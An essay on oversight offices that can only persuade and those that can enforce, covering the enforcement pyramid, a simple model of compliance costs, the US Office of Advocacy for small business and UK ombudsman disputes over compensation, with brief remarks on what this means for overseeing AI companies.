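# Oversight offices that can only persuade, offices that can enforce, and the design of an AI safety office

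## Offices that persuade and offices that compel

An oversight office is a public body that monitors whether others, usually ministries, companies or whole industries, follow a set of rules or standards. Nearly all oversight offices investigate and report, but they differ in what they can do next. A food inspectorate that finds rats in a kitchen can close the kitchen. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints from the public, can find that a department has treated someone badly and propose a remedy, but the department has to agree to it because an ombudsman's report is generally not legally binding.

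The ombudsman's office is persuasion-only. It can investigate, recommend and publish, but it cannot order, fine or prosecute. The food inspectorate has enforcement powers, meaning legal authority to impose a consequence for non-compliance, such as a binding order, a fine or a ban from the market. Governments have used both designs for the bodies that oversee companies building the most capable AI models. The choice between them long predates AI, and the theory of regulation offers a partial answer, though the evidence for it is weaker than its influence suggests.

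### Powers that come apart

When people say an office has or lacks "teeth," they lump together at least six powers, and a legislature can grant almost any of them without the others.

| Power | What the office can do | What the recipient can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To obtain information | Demand documents, testimony or access | Hand everything over and change nothing |
| To publish | Put findings and recommendations before the public | Sit out the bad press |
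| To require a reply | Make the recipient answer by a deadline, with reasons | Refuse, so long as it explains why |
| To order | Tell the recipient what to do, with the force of law | Disobey, if nobody can punish disobedience |
| To fine | Impose a financial penalty | Pay, and carry on if the breach earns more |
| To go to court | Ask a judge to enforce an order or punish a breach | Fight the case and gain time |

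The power to obtain information is the power outsiders most easily mistake for enforcement. An office may be able to make a chief executive testify under oath but have no say over what the company does afterward. The law usually has to penalize refusal to testify, but that penalty only protects the inquiry.

An office's power to investigate may or may not include opening an inquiry without a complaint. Gill (2025), in *Access to Public Services and Access to Justice*, describes the Northern Ireland Public Services Ombudsman, who gained this power through a 2016 act and was the first ombudsman in the United Kingdom to have it. She must reasonably suspect systemic maladministration or injustice, and must first send the body concerned a proposal giving her reasons. The power matters because the people worst affected may never complain. Her office had received no complaints from asylum seekers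 and refugees, and learned of their difficulties from civil society groups.

Advocacy here means speaking for the people a rule affects. It is a task rather than a power, and many kinds of office do it. Of these, the US Office of Advocacy for small business most fully combines it with monitoring and persuasion.

### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of how persuasion and sanctions fit together is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, a scholar of law and economics, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. They argued that many companies comply without being threatened and many others do not, so they disagreed both with those who thought companies obey only under threat and with those who thought gentle persuasion was enough.

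They started from a piece of game theory by the political scientist John Scholz. He treated regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner but both lose if both cheat. He recommended that the regulator play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating as long as the firm does, punishing it at once if it cheats, and cooperating again if it returns to compliance.

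Ayres and Braithwaite replaced the single punishment with a series of escalating responses, which they drew as a pyramid because most of the activity takes place at the bottom. In their example, the regulator first tries persuasion. If that fails, it escalates in turn to a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally revocation. They did not insist on these particular steps, which would suit a nursing home better than a bank.

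A regulator whose only sanction is severe is weaker than it looks. If it can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, it will almost never do so, and the station knows this. Small and moderate penalties make the threat of punishment believable. Rising penalties also discourage delay, because a firm that can negotiate for a year without penalty has every reason to do so.

The stronger claim is that persuasion works better when a sanction stands behind it. Part of the reasoning is about fairness to firms that already behave well. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who roughly estimated from his time in American price control during the Second World War that a fifth of firms would obey any rule, one in twenty would try to evade it, and the remaining three quarters would probably comply if the threat to the evaders was credible. On these figures, which are one official's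 impressions, the sanction is mainly for the three quarters, who do not want to comply while others evade the rule.

Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* cites a survey of 96 Australian regulators. One cluster had huge powers but hardly ever used them; a lawyer for a consumer group called the broadcasting tribunal's method "regulation by raised eyebrows". Braithwaite called such agencies "benign big guns". He conceded that the data could not show whether they achieved their goals any better than the others did, so the survey shows only that regulators with huge powers sometimes rely on persuasion.

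Later reviews give the pyramid limited support. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect at the company level. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect, though it varied with the type of study. Only mixtures of several measures deterred consistently. Braithwaite cites this finding as support for the pyramid, and it fits, but a study of mixed measures does not test whether applying them in escalating order caused the effect. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), the less rigorous studies were more likely to find an effect, which is another reason for caution.

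### Does the threat make firms close up?

The main objection to sanctions is that they make the regulated party defensive. People who think of themselves as responsible resent being treated as suspects. Their lawyers start reading every request, firms share methods of resistance, and the regulator answers each loophole with a more detailed rule. For an oversight office, the worst effect is that it loses information. Ayres and Braithwaite accept this. In Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes and coal mines, inspectors learned much more when they came as friendly advisers than when they walked in like police officers.

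They reply that the friendly adviser also needs a sanction in reserve. Much of what inspectors know comes from insiders. A mine's safety director, for example, takes the inspector aside, says that head office has refused to pay for a repair, and points to the file that proves it. Some informants do this because they think it is right. Others do it because they fear punishment and expect those who cooperate to be punished last, but they have no such reason to cooperate if the regulator never punishes anyone. The safety director also gains from the inspector's visit only if head office has some reason to care what the inspector wants.

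This seems right but incomplete, because some evidence from the same fieldwork does not fit it. In places where inspectors never prosecuted, profit-making nursing homes still quite often agreed to expensive changes. When asked why, managers said that it was the law or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. So persuasion can work without sanctions. The fieldwork cannot establish how often it does, because it relied on interviews and observation and was not designed to estimate frequencies.

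Gezelius's *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (2019) may explain some of the variation. He argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to succeed where the law matches what people in the trade already think is right, and that a penalty otherwise looks like bullying.

### A simple model of compliance

Economists since Gary Becker, who published his analysis of crime and punishment in 1968, have often treated obedience as a calculation. In its simplest form, a firm complies when

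C < p × (F + R)

where C is the cost of complying, p the chance that somebody detects a breach, F the fine, and R the loss of reputation or political standing that follows detection. The right-hand side is the loss a firm should expect if it breaks the rule.

A hypothetical firm would spend 20 to comply with a rule and lose 50 in reputation if it were caught breaking it, and the chance of detection is 0.3. With no fine, the expected loss from breaking the rule is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is less than 20, so the firm breaks it. A fine of 100 raises the expected loss to 0.3 × 150 = 45, so the firm complies. With no fine but a 0.5 chance of detection, the expected loss is 25, which is also enough to make the firm comply.

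A fine of 100 is far more than this case needs, since at a detection rate of 0.3 any fine above about 17 is enough. At a rate of 0.1 the fine has to exceed 150, and at 0.02 it has to exceed 950. An office that rarely finds anything therefore needs penalties so large that it may not dare to impose them, as with the television station.

If an office cannot fine, a firm's expected loss from a breach cannot exceed R, the amount it loses when the breach is exposed, however good the office's inspectors are. Suppose compliance costs the firm 20. If the firm loses 50 from exposure, the office succeeds once it detects more than two breaches in five. If the firm loses only 15, the office fails even when it detects every breach. So persuasion backed by publicity works only when exposure would cost the firm more than compliance and the office detects enough of the breaches.

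The objection about defensiveness amounts to saying that a higher F lowers p. In the example, the fine of 100 stops working only if it lowers the probability of detection from 0.3 to about 0.13. A firm could manage that by hiding its records if the office depends on the firm's goodwill to see them, but this would be much harder if the office could demand them.

The clearest measurement of R comes from British finance, where the authorities made a single public announcement per case, with the penalty attached, so the fall in the share price was fairly easy to isolate. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines. These losses followed the announcement of a legal penalty, so an office that can only publish recommendations cannot assume it would move the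 price as much. The losses also appeared only when the firm had harmed its own customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, the 2011 version of the paper found that news of the fine had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that fines for harming third parties should be much larger. The most severe harms people fear from AI models would fall largely on strangers to the company, and on this evidence R would then be close to zero unless politicians or the public supplied it.

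Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done.

The model's worst fault is that it treats every breach as a choice, when many come from error or incapacity. A firm whose staff misread the rule has not weighed C against anything, and a firm without engineers who can run the required test will not acquire them by paying a fine. Detection still helps the first firm by revealing its mistake, but the second needs technical help or more time. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that even the best AI governance system only reduces risk, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for an isolated failure. F should therefore be the fine a regulator would actually impose, which may be small after an honest accident.

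Firms that do choose whether to comply don't always decide by cost, either. Gezelius says that empirical research has mostly refuted purely cost-and-reward accounts of compliance, or at least strongly modified them. Some firms comply even at a loss. At the other extreme, regulators told Braithwaite of nursing home owners who resented instructions so much that they let the authorities close them down, and no fine would have changed their minds. The cost-and-reward model is still useful for firms between these extremes, and for checking whether an office's powers could work on a firm that does weigh costs.

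The consequence can also come from outside the office. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite describes "networked escalation" for poor countries whose governments struggle to stand up to powerful corporations. He argues that regulation needs third parties in any case, because those with money will otherwise capture it. A persuasion-only office can similarly take its findings to a prosecutor, a legislature or the press, but it then depends on them to act.

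### Why acceptance rates mislead

An office that can only persuade has no fines or convictions to report, so it tends to report its acceptance rate, the share of its recommendations that the recipient agrees to. This figure is easy to produce, but the office can influence it by choosing what to recommend. An office that recommends only what it expects the recipient to accept can reach 100 per cent without changing anything the recipient does.

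Gill's report, written at the University of Glasgow, warns against judging an office by how often its recommendations are accepted, because the office will be tempted to weaken them until the government finds them acceptable. The warning came out of a discussion among ombudsman institutions and academics from seven countries. Some participants also thought that a rejected recommendation may do more good in the long run, and mentioned an Irish case in which the government carried out the recommendations after eight years. An annual acceptance rate would have counted that case as a failure, probably permanently.

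A department can also accept a recommendation, earn credit for it in the annual report, and never find the staff to carry it out. The office learns of this only if it follows up, and following up costs money that could pay for a new investigation.

An office's acceptance rate also depends on its mix of cases. Suppose an office makes 100 recommendations in a year. Ninety ask for an apology or a corrected form, and the recipients accept them all. Ten ask for a change of policy, and the recipients accept one. The office can truthfully report a rate of 91 per cent, even though recipients rejected nine of the ten recommendations that mattered most. Scoring AI developers on the promises they have kept raises the same problem.

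A better record would list the important recommendations separately, show which ones the recipient carried out and by when, and include confirmation from someone other than the recipient. It would still omit the changes a body makes because it knows the office may investigate it. Participants in Gill's discussion thought that the preparatory work for an inquiry could prompt such changes by itself. The record would also credit the office with changes the recipient would have made anyway, and only a comparison with similar bodies outside the office's remit could identify and exclude those.

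Offices that can punish have the same problem, because a count of penalties is no easier to interpret. Ayres and Braithwaite report that by 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak. A new administration's policy of deregulation caused the fall, and by 1984, after a political backlash, the number had risen to 30 per cent above the 1977 level.

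## The US Office of Advocacy for small business

The Office of Advocacy is a unit of about 50 people inside the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that guarantees loans to small American firms and helps them compete for government contracts. The office monitors other parts of the government rather than companies. Its staff read the rules federal agencies propose, tell an agency when a rule would burden small firms too much, and report to Congress each year on whether agencies obey the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980. They cannot block a rule, rewrite it or punish the agency that proposed it.

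Congress made the office independent after small-business groups complained. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *SBA Office of Advocacy* (2022) reports that these groups told Congress in the early 1970s that the Small Business Administration (SBA) was doing too little to win them relief from regulation. In 1974, Congress let the SBA appoint an advocate. The groups then objected that the advocate answered to an administrator who answered to the White House, so in 1976 Congress made the office a separate unit under a Chief Counsel, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. A report accompanying the 1976 law warned against giving the job to "a 'yes' man for the Agency", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy* (2025).

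The same law requires every federal agency to give the Chief Counsel the information he considers necessary, so the office can investigate, but it has no enforcement powers. Until fiscal year 2012, the office was funded through the SBA's own budget, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025). A 2010 law required a separate account for the office, although the SBA must still provide its office space and equipment.

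### What an agency must do, and how it can avoid doing it

Congress passed the Regulatory Flexibility Act because many of the costs of obeying a rule are fixed, so they are higher per unit for small firms. If a form costs any firm $10,000 a year to complete, a firm that sells a million units a year pays one cent per unit, and a firm that sells 10,000 pays a dollar.

The Act requires an agency planning a rule to decide first whether it will have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". Small entities are small businesses, small nonprofits and local governments with fewer than 50,000 people. If so, the agency publishes an initial analysis with the proposed rule. In it, the agency explains why it is acting, estimates how many small entities the rule will affect, describes what they will have to do, and sets out alternatives that would reach the same goal at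 less cost to them. After the public comments, the agency publishes a second analysis with the final rule, responding to the comments and giving its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. It does not have to choose the cheapest alternative, and it may adopt the rule it originally planned.

An agency can also skip both analyses if its head certifies that the rule will not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small entities, and gives a factual basis for saying so. Congress deliberately left "significant" and "substantial" undefined because it thought agencies differed too much for a single threshold. As a result, the agency that would have to do the analyses also decides, at least at first, whether they are necessary. The analyses are also not required for rules that an agency issues without first proposing them.

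Agencies often use certification. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined rules from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 at four of them: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Energy Department, the agency that runs Medicare, and the SBA itself. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025) reports that 55 of the 75 rules examined (73 per cent) were certified and the other 20 had full analyses. Many rules cost small firms very little, so the high share of certified rules does not prove evasion.

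### Before and after the courts could look

Until 1996 an agency that ignored the Act faced no legal consequence. The Chief Counsel could file a brief as a "friend of the court" when somebody challenged a rule, but this helped little because judges could not directly review whether the agency had complied with the Act.

The office's first annual report, in 1983, described spotty compliance, and its later reports continued to do so for years. In 1994 GAO concluded that compliance "varied widely". Some agencies regularly satisfied the Act, the SBA considered others "recalcitrant", and the rest varied from year to year or between subagencies. GAO was summarizing the office's own annual reports, so its conclusion only weakly supports what the Chief Counsel had been saying, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *20 Years of the Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2000) presents it as confirmation.

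Delegates to White House conferences on small business asked in 1986 and again in 1995 for courts to review whether agencies complied with the Regulatory Flexibility Act. Congress granted this in 1996 with the Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act (SBREFA). A small firm that challenges a final rule can now ask the court to review the agency's compliance.

Before the EPA or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposes a rule that is likely to need a full analysis, SBREFA also requires it to convene a panel with the Chief Counsel and the White House office that reviews regulations. The panel hears from representatives of small entities and reports within 60 days, and its report goes into the public record. Congress extended this requirement to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010.

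The SBA Office of Advocacy soon noticed a difference. In its *Annual Report of the Chief Counsel for Advocacy* (1998), which covers 1997, it wrote that the potential for litigation "unquestionably has provided a major incentive" to comply, but complained that non-compliance persisted. It filed its first friend-of-the-court brief in January 1998, and the court sent the challenged rule back to the agency within months. Agencies also began to ask for advice earlier. In 2000 the office's staff spent about 4,300 hours on rules that agencies had not yet proposed, and about 4,900 hours on EPA and OSHA panels. That year the office answered "Yes and no" to its own question of whether there had been progress.

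Most of this evidence comes from the office itself, which gained influence from the change, and nobody compared agencies exposed to lawsuits with agencies that were not. The explanation is still plausible. When a court sends a rule back, the agency can face months of extra work, and the office can help it avoid that. The office's advice therefore became more valuable, although its own powers had barely grown. But the threat depends on a small firm having the money and patience to sue.

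The panels' effect is harder to judge. By late 2003 the two agencies had convened 33 of them, 27 for the EPA, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Report on the Regulatory Flexibility Act, FY 2003* (2004). Agencies withdrew two of the rules the panels reviewed, but the panels may not have been the reason. OSHA's ergonomics rule, meant to prevent injuries from repetitive or awkward work, went through a panel in spring 1999. The panel may have influenced the rule but did not stop it from becoming final in November 2000. Four months later, the president signed a congressional resolution that cancelled the rule.

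### The duty to respond

President George W. Bush gave the office another tool in August 2002 with Executive Order 13272. Agencies had to publish their procedures for weighing effects on small entities, send the office drafts of rules likely to have a significant impact, and consider its written comments. They also had to publish a response to those comments with the final rule. Congress wrote this duty to respond into law in the Small Business Jobs Act of 2010. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024) reports on the order and the 2010 act in a single chapter.

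In the order's first year, a handful of agencies issued final rules on which the SBA Office of Advocacy had publicly commented. All of them addressed the comments, but the office conceded that "they did not all adopt Advocacy's recommendations". An agency with a decent reason to reject a recommendation can satisfy the duty to address comments by writing that reason down. The written explanation still helps the office and anyone who later sues.

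The order also made the office responsible for training agencies in the Act. In 2003 the office counted 66 departments, agencies and commissions that needed training and planned to reach all of them before fiscal year 2008. In 2025 GAO found that almost half of rulemaking agencies had received no training since 2003. An office of this size cannot easily both review thousands of rules and train the people who write them, and some agencies may break the Act because they haven't been taught how to follow it.

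GAO and the SBA Office of Advocacy disagree about how well agencies now comply with the Act. GAO concluded that the four agencies it reviewed generally met the Act's requirements, though they could make more use of guidance. The office disputes this in its *Statement of Actions Letter dated 10/8/2025* (2025), where the Chief Counsel claims that agencies wrongly certified about two thirds of the most important rules, at a cost to small businesses of more than $100 billion. The office also accuses GAO of choosing agencies without considering which ones affect small firms most. GAO had chosen the four that published the most significant final rules and the most analyses.

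Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different rules, and the rest probably comes from the two undefined words. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 firms $2,000 each. One official could honestly certify that this is not significant, and another could disagree. An agency does not have to accept the office's view, and a court will settle the matter only if somebody sues.

### One rule, from warning to reversal

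The Treasury's beneficial ownership rule required millions of companies to tell the government who really owns or controls them, so that criminals could not hide money behind anonymous firms. *Trump's Regulatory Rollback* (Mulligan, 2025), Senate testimony by the current Chief Counsel, Casey Mulligan, gives the office's account of what happened.

The office warned the Treasury that reporting would be expensive for small entities, but the Treasury finalized the rule in 2022 anyway. Small firms kept complaining to the office as they prepared to comply. In March 2025, two months after a new president took office, the Treasury issued an interim final rule, which takes effect without a proposal and is open to comment afterward. It shifted the duty to report from domestic firms to foreign ones. In May, the office sent a comment letter commending the change. Mulligan estimates that the change will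 save small businesses almost $50 billion over ten years.

The complaint about cost was much the same in 2022 and 2025, and the main change was the government. The office may have helped by continuing to raise the complaint and giving the new officials a ready-made case. But the Treasury was already looking for rules to cut, and it could have found this one without help because millions of firms had to obey it. The office won only when the agency agreed with it, so the case is poor evidence of persuasion.

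The interim rule also shows a gap in the Act. The Act does not require its analyses for a final rule issued without a proposal, so an agency can add or remove a burden without publishing a comparison of alternatives.

### What the savings figures measure

The office's best-known measure of success is the money it says it has saved small firms. Traditionally, it counts the capital or compliance costs that a rule would have imposed in its first year but that the regulating agency removed after the office intervened. It takes most of its figures from that agency and some from industry. It counts the whole saving in the year when the agency takes final action, according to *Federal watchdog office saves small businesses $2.4 billion in regulatory costs*, a release in the Bluffton Icon.

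The Congressional Research Service collected the figures for 2015 to 2021, and its 2025 paper adds those for 2023.

| Fiscal year | Letters to agencies | Claimed savings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20 | over $1.6 billion |
| 2016 | 20 | $1.4 billion |
| 2017 | 24 | $1.151 billion |
| 2018 | 17 | $255.3 million |
| 2019 | 22 | $773 million |
| 2020 | 19 | $2.259 billion |
| 2021 | 17 | $3.277 billion |
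| 2023 | 46 | $91.3 million |

The office's yearly savings do not track the number of letters it sends. It sent seventeen letters in both 2018 and 2021, but savings were $255 million in 2018 and nearly thirteen times as much in 2021. The year with the most letters had the smallest savings. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, takes the low recent figures as a sign that agencies under President Biden could not or would not address the office's concerns. That may be right, but a single large rule can swing a year's total, and the savings from a letter may not be counted until two or three years after it is written. The figures do not track the office's leadership any better, since the post of Chief Counsel was vacant in 2020 and 2021, two of the best years for savings in the table.

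More seriously, nobody knows what the agency would have done if the office had not objected. Suppose an agency proposes a rule that would cost small firms $500 million. The office objects, and so do three trade associations, a dozen members of Congress and the White House reviewers. The final rule costs $300 million. The office can record a saving of $200 million, and so can everyone else who objected. The agency may even have started high because it expected to give way. The Congressional Research Service calls it "nearly impossible" to determine which changes agencies would have made if the office did not exist. The savings figure also includes the costs that firms avoided but leaves out the protection that workers or customers lost when the agency weakened the rule.

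The latest figure is far larger, and the office calculated it differently. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *First Year Report* (2026) claims $110 billion in savings and changes to 23 regulations in the first year of President Trump's second term. Four months earlier, *Advocacy Celebrates 45 Years of the Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2025) had claimed $48.3 billion in savings from 14 regulations.

These totals cover many years, so they cannot be compared with the first-year savings in the table. Two rules appear to account for most of the $110 billion. The ownership rule accounts for almost $50 billion over ten years. The other rule governs who may enroll in subsidized health insurance, and Mulligan expects it to cut the federal deficit by $150 billion. He reasons that small businesses and their employees provide a large part of federal revenue, since enterprises with fewer than 500 employees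 pay 39 per cent of the nation's wages, and he estimates their share of the saving at $50 billion or more. That is an estimate of taxes they may not have to pay in future, not of savings from reduced paperwork. By the same method, the office could claim credit for almost any cut in federal spending.

The report also compares annualized figures of $15.7 billion for Trump's first year back in office and $425.8 million for Biden's first year. But the office had earlier reported $3.277 billion for fiscal year 2021, which overlaps with Biden's first year by about eight months. The dates and the method of annualizing may explain the gap, but a figure this sensitive to method is weak evidence of the office's influence.

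### Whose voice the office carries

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it should control. An advocate is supposed to take its constituents' side, but it runs the related risk of serving only the ones who are organized.

The Office of Advocacy cannot review every rule closely, so in 2003 it said that it took its direction from small businesses and concentrated on the rules they named as priorities. Trade associations pay people to read the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of proposed rules, which a roofer with six employees does not read. The office's staff regularly met trade associations, and when an agency had no estimate of a rule's costs, the office used the industry's. An association could therefore help choose which rules the office worked on, and supply both the argument and the cost estimate. Some associations have large companies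 among their members, which may want something quite different from what the roofer wants.

The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 report for the Center for Progressive Reform in which Sidney Shapiro and James Goodwin accused the Office of Advocacy of politicizing small-business concerns and undermining public health and safety. Opponents of a 2015 bill to strengthen the office said it would increase the power of "the professional lobbying class in Washington". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, urged senators to consider Mulligan's nomination quickly. This fits the criticism but does not prove it, since a lobby that represents large firms may have its own reasons to support a nominee who is also good for small ones.

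The usual answer to the criticism that the office lacks balance is that Congress did not ask for balance. Congress created the office because large companies had lobbyists and small ones mostly did not, and the agency that proposes a rule already argues for it. The office also says it seeks a level playing field, with no special exemptions for small firms. Some of its positions set small firms against large ones. For example, Mulligan objects to a Medicare system that pays hospitals more than independent doctors for the same service, and he argues that big businesses asked for many of the rules that hold back their small competitors.

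To show whom it listens to, the office reports that in the year to January 2026 it met 12,340 small businesses, visited 48 states and took 462 submissions through a hotline. Such contacts can turn up facts that a lobbyist in Washington may not know. For example, OSHA's proposed rule on heat at work would have required shade for farm workers, but a watermelon farmer in Arizona told the office that his crew harvests at night.

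The disagreement over hospital payments is better evidence in the office's favor than the number of meetings, because a meeting count doesn't show whose opinion ended up in a letter. A fair test would be to take the rules on which large and small firms want different things and count how often the office sided with each. Even if the office did well on this test, the critics' claim about balance would still stand, because the workers whom the heat rule would protect are represented in this process only through OSHA.

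The office may soon represent larger firms as well. In August 2026 the SBA proposed new size standards that would classify more than 110,000 additional companies as small (Bennet 2026, *SBA to Simplify Small Business Size Standards*). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Proposed Small-Biz Standards Could Hurt Smaller Cos* expect the smaller firms to find it harder to win government contracts. The Regulatory Flexibility Act generally uses the SBA's definition of a small business, so the office would also speak for the added companies, which would be better able to make themselves heard than a small business like the roofer's.

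### The power Congress would not grant

Supporters of the office have tried for years to let it do more than comment. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2011, 2014, 2015 and 2017 that would have let the Chief Counsel issue rules on how agencies must comply with the Act, but none became law. A Senate bill with the same aim, the Advocacy Empowerment Act of 2019, also failed.

The office still could not have vetoed a rule on clean water or workplace safety, but it could have told agencies how to carry out their analyses and perhaps defined "significant" and "substantial." Those definitions would have directly addressed the certification problem. Supporters cited GAO's repeated finding that agencies complied inconsistently because the terms were undefined.

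Opponents replied that the bills gave agencies more duties but no more money, and that industry would use each new requirement to delay or defeat rules. The latter concern had merit, since under SBREFA every extra step in the analysis could become an argument in court. Opponents also noted that the bills offered small firms no direct help, such as subsidies or free compliance advice. A further objection is that the Chief Counsel would have written procedural rules for a process in which he argues for one side. Canada's Information Commissioner, who gained the power to issue orders, does not have this conflict of roles.

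The Prove It Act of 2016, a narrower attempt, would have let the Chief Counsel ask the White House office that reviews regulations to check a doubtful certification. If the reviewers found that the rule would have a significant impact, the agency would have had to carry out both analyses. Someone other than the advocate or the agency would have made the decision, which seems the better design, although the reviewers work for the same president as most of the agencies. Senators reintroduced the bill in 2017, again without success.

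### An advocate under a friendly government

Mulligan, a University of Chicago economist, took office in August 2025 as the first confirmed Chief Counsel since January 2017. The House Committee on Small Business had complained in its *Letter to President Trump re. Advocacy* (2025) that the vacancy left the office "rudderless". When President Trump nominated Mulligan, he said he wanted to "slash regulations", according to the Washington Examiner's *A little-known watchdog post at SBA is on track to be filled*. An executive order had already directed agencies to look for rules that place undue burdens on small businesses.

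The office's work has changed accordingly. Mulligan told the Senate that agencies now come to the office for help and ask which rules they should revise. By January 2026 it had raised more than 350 issues with them. As the office presents its work, it now does relatively less checking of whether agencies analyzed new rules properly and more suggesting of old rules to repeal. Mulligan also says that small firms used to keep quiet for fear of retaliation by regulators and now speak openly. If he is right, the office is learning more than it did, but he has an interest in believing this.

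In its *First Year Report* the SBA Office of Advocacy praises the president's campaign against regulation and blames the previous administration's "bureaucrats" for $6 trillion in costs. Because of this agreement with the president, officials in a future administration may read the office's letters as the work of an opponent. The office already loses people when the presidency changes hands, because each administration reappoints or replaces the regional advocates who meet small firms around the country. After all these posts fell vacant in January 2021, the office recorded no qualifying outreach events by regional advocates for that fiscal year.

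Some evidence suggests that the office will still oppose agencies under this president. It says it persuaded several agencies to help stop an import charge on lumber that a business in Maine faced only because its road ran through Canada, and that it got two shipments of toys released in time for Christmas. These were favors to individual firms, and easy for the government to grant. A harder test would be whether the office opposes a major rule that the White House wants but small firms can't afford.

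## Ombudsmen facing governments and ombudsmen facing firms

The Office of Advocacy tries to change a rule before anyone has to obey it. An ombudsman usually comes in later, after somebody has suffered a loss, and asks whoever caused it to put it right. The United Kingdom's public ombudsmen and Canada's Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments (OBSI) can make this request but cannot order anyone to pay. The UK ombudsmen deal with government departments, councils and health services, which answer to elected politicians, while OBSI deals with private firms, which answer to their owners.

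### When a public body has to be persuaded

The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman (SPSO) can lay a special report before the Scottish Parliament if a public body causes an injustice and does not remedy it. Parliament then decides what, if anything, to do. According to the SPSO's *Will the Ombudsman's recommendations be accepted?* (2021), public bodies usually comply, and the office had not needed to issue a special report since it opened in 2002.

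Public bodies may comply because they do not want an ombudsman to criticize them in front of politicians, or because many recommendations, such as an apology or a small payment, are easy to carry out.

Persuading a government is harder when the remedy is expensive. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), who investigates UK government departments and the National Health Service in England, can also make a special report to Parliament. Three of the PHSO's investigations led to long disputes over money.

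One case concerned workers who lost much of their occupational pensions when their employers' schemes closed without enough money to pay them. In 2006 the Ombudsman found that official leaflets had been misleading about how safe such schemes were. Ministers rejected the finding, some of the workers sued, and in 2008 the Court of Appeal gave the judgment known as *Bradley*, after one of the workers.

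The court held that an ombudsman's findings do not bind a minister. But a minister cannot reject a finding merely because he prefers his own view of the same facts, even if that view is reasonable. He needs cogent reasons for rejecting the finding itself, so he has to explain what is wrong with the ombudsman's evidence and reasoning. A judge can then decide whether the rejection was rational. The minister failed this test on the finding about the leaflets.

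*Bradley* gives less protection to recommendations than to findings. A minister can accept that officials behaved badly and that people suffered for it, and still decline to pay the recommended compensation, as long as that decision is lawful. The judgment resembles the American duty to respond to the Office of Advocacy's comments, except that a British court will also consider whether the reasons for rejecting a finding are sound.

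Equitable Life was a large insurer that had promised some policyholders more than it could afford. It closed to new customers in 2000, and many savers lost part of their retirement money. In 2008 the Ombudsman found that regulators had failed to supervise the company properly for years, and recommended a compensation scheme. The government accepted some of the findings, rejected others, and offered a narrower scheme. Policyholders sued, and in 2009 the court applied *Bradley* and held that the government had rejected some findings without cogent reasons. A new government agreed in 2010 to fund compensation for part of the losses. The lawsuit helped policyholders keep pressing their claim, but the change of government probably did more to get it paid.

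### The women's state pension

The dispute over women's pensions may not be finished. In 1995 Parliament passed a law raising women's state pension age from 60 to 65, in stages from 2010. Many women born in the 1950s later complained that nobody had told them in time to plan for it. The Ombudsman started investigating in 2018 and published a final report in March 2024.

The report was less critical than the campaigners had hoped. The Ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions had communicated the change adequately until 2004, but then began writing to the women individually 28 months late. The six women whose complaints served as a sample had lost chances to make informed decisions, but the Ombudsman did not find that they had suffered direct financial loss. It suggested paying each of them £1,000 to £2,950 and providing a remedy for other women who had suffered the same injustice.

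The change in pension age affected about 3.6 million women, and the government said compensating them could cost £10.5 billion, according to Sky News' *WASPI women compensation bid rejected again after government review* (2026). That is roughly the cost of paying all of them at the top of the range. The Ombudsman had not asked for every woman to be paid that much, and had accepted that some already knew about the change and that others could not have done anything differently.

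The government refused to pay compensation in December 2024. Campaigners challenged the refusal in court, and during the case a 2007 research report came to light. Officials had left its findings out of their advice to ministers. The government agreed to reconsider but refused again in January 2026. The UK Government's *Government’s new decision* (2026) apologizes for the delay and accepts the finding of maladministration, but disputes the Ombudsman's approach to injustice and rules out compensation.

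The government argues, in part, that earlier letters would not have made much difference. The 2007 research was about unrequested pension forecasts that the department had sent to 16 million people. Only 30 per cent of people in their forties, and 59 per cent of women in their fifties, had read any of the mailing. The government takes a rough midpoint of 45 per cent and concludes that most of the women would not have read and remembered a letter about their pension age. It adds that most of them already knew the age was changing, that nobody could now establish what each woman knew 20 years ago, and that flat payments would go to many women who had lost nothing.

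Some of this is persuasive. In the same research, 46 per cent of people who said they knew a lot about pensions had read the mailing, compared with 16 per cent of those who knew little or nothing, so an earlier letter would have missed many of the women who most needed it. But a forecast of how much pension someone might get is easier to ignore than a letter saying the pension will start years later than expected. And 45 per cent of 3.6 million women would still have been about 1.6 million readers, some of whom would have learned something they could use.

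The government also refused to pay the six sample complainants. It could not plausibly cite cost, because they would have received at most £17,700 in total. It said that paying them would not be appropriate when there was no scheme for anyone else. Presumably it also saw that paying six women would make it harder to refuse the rest.

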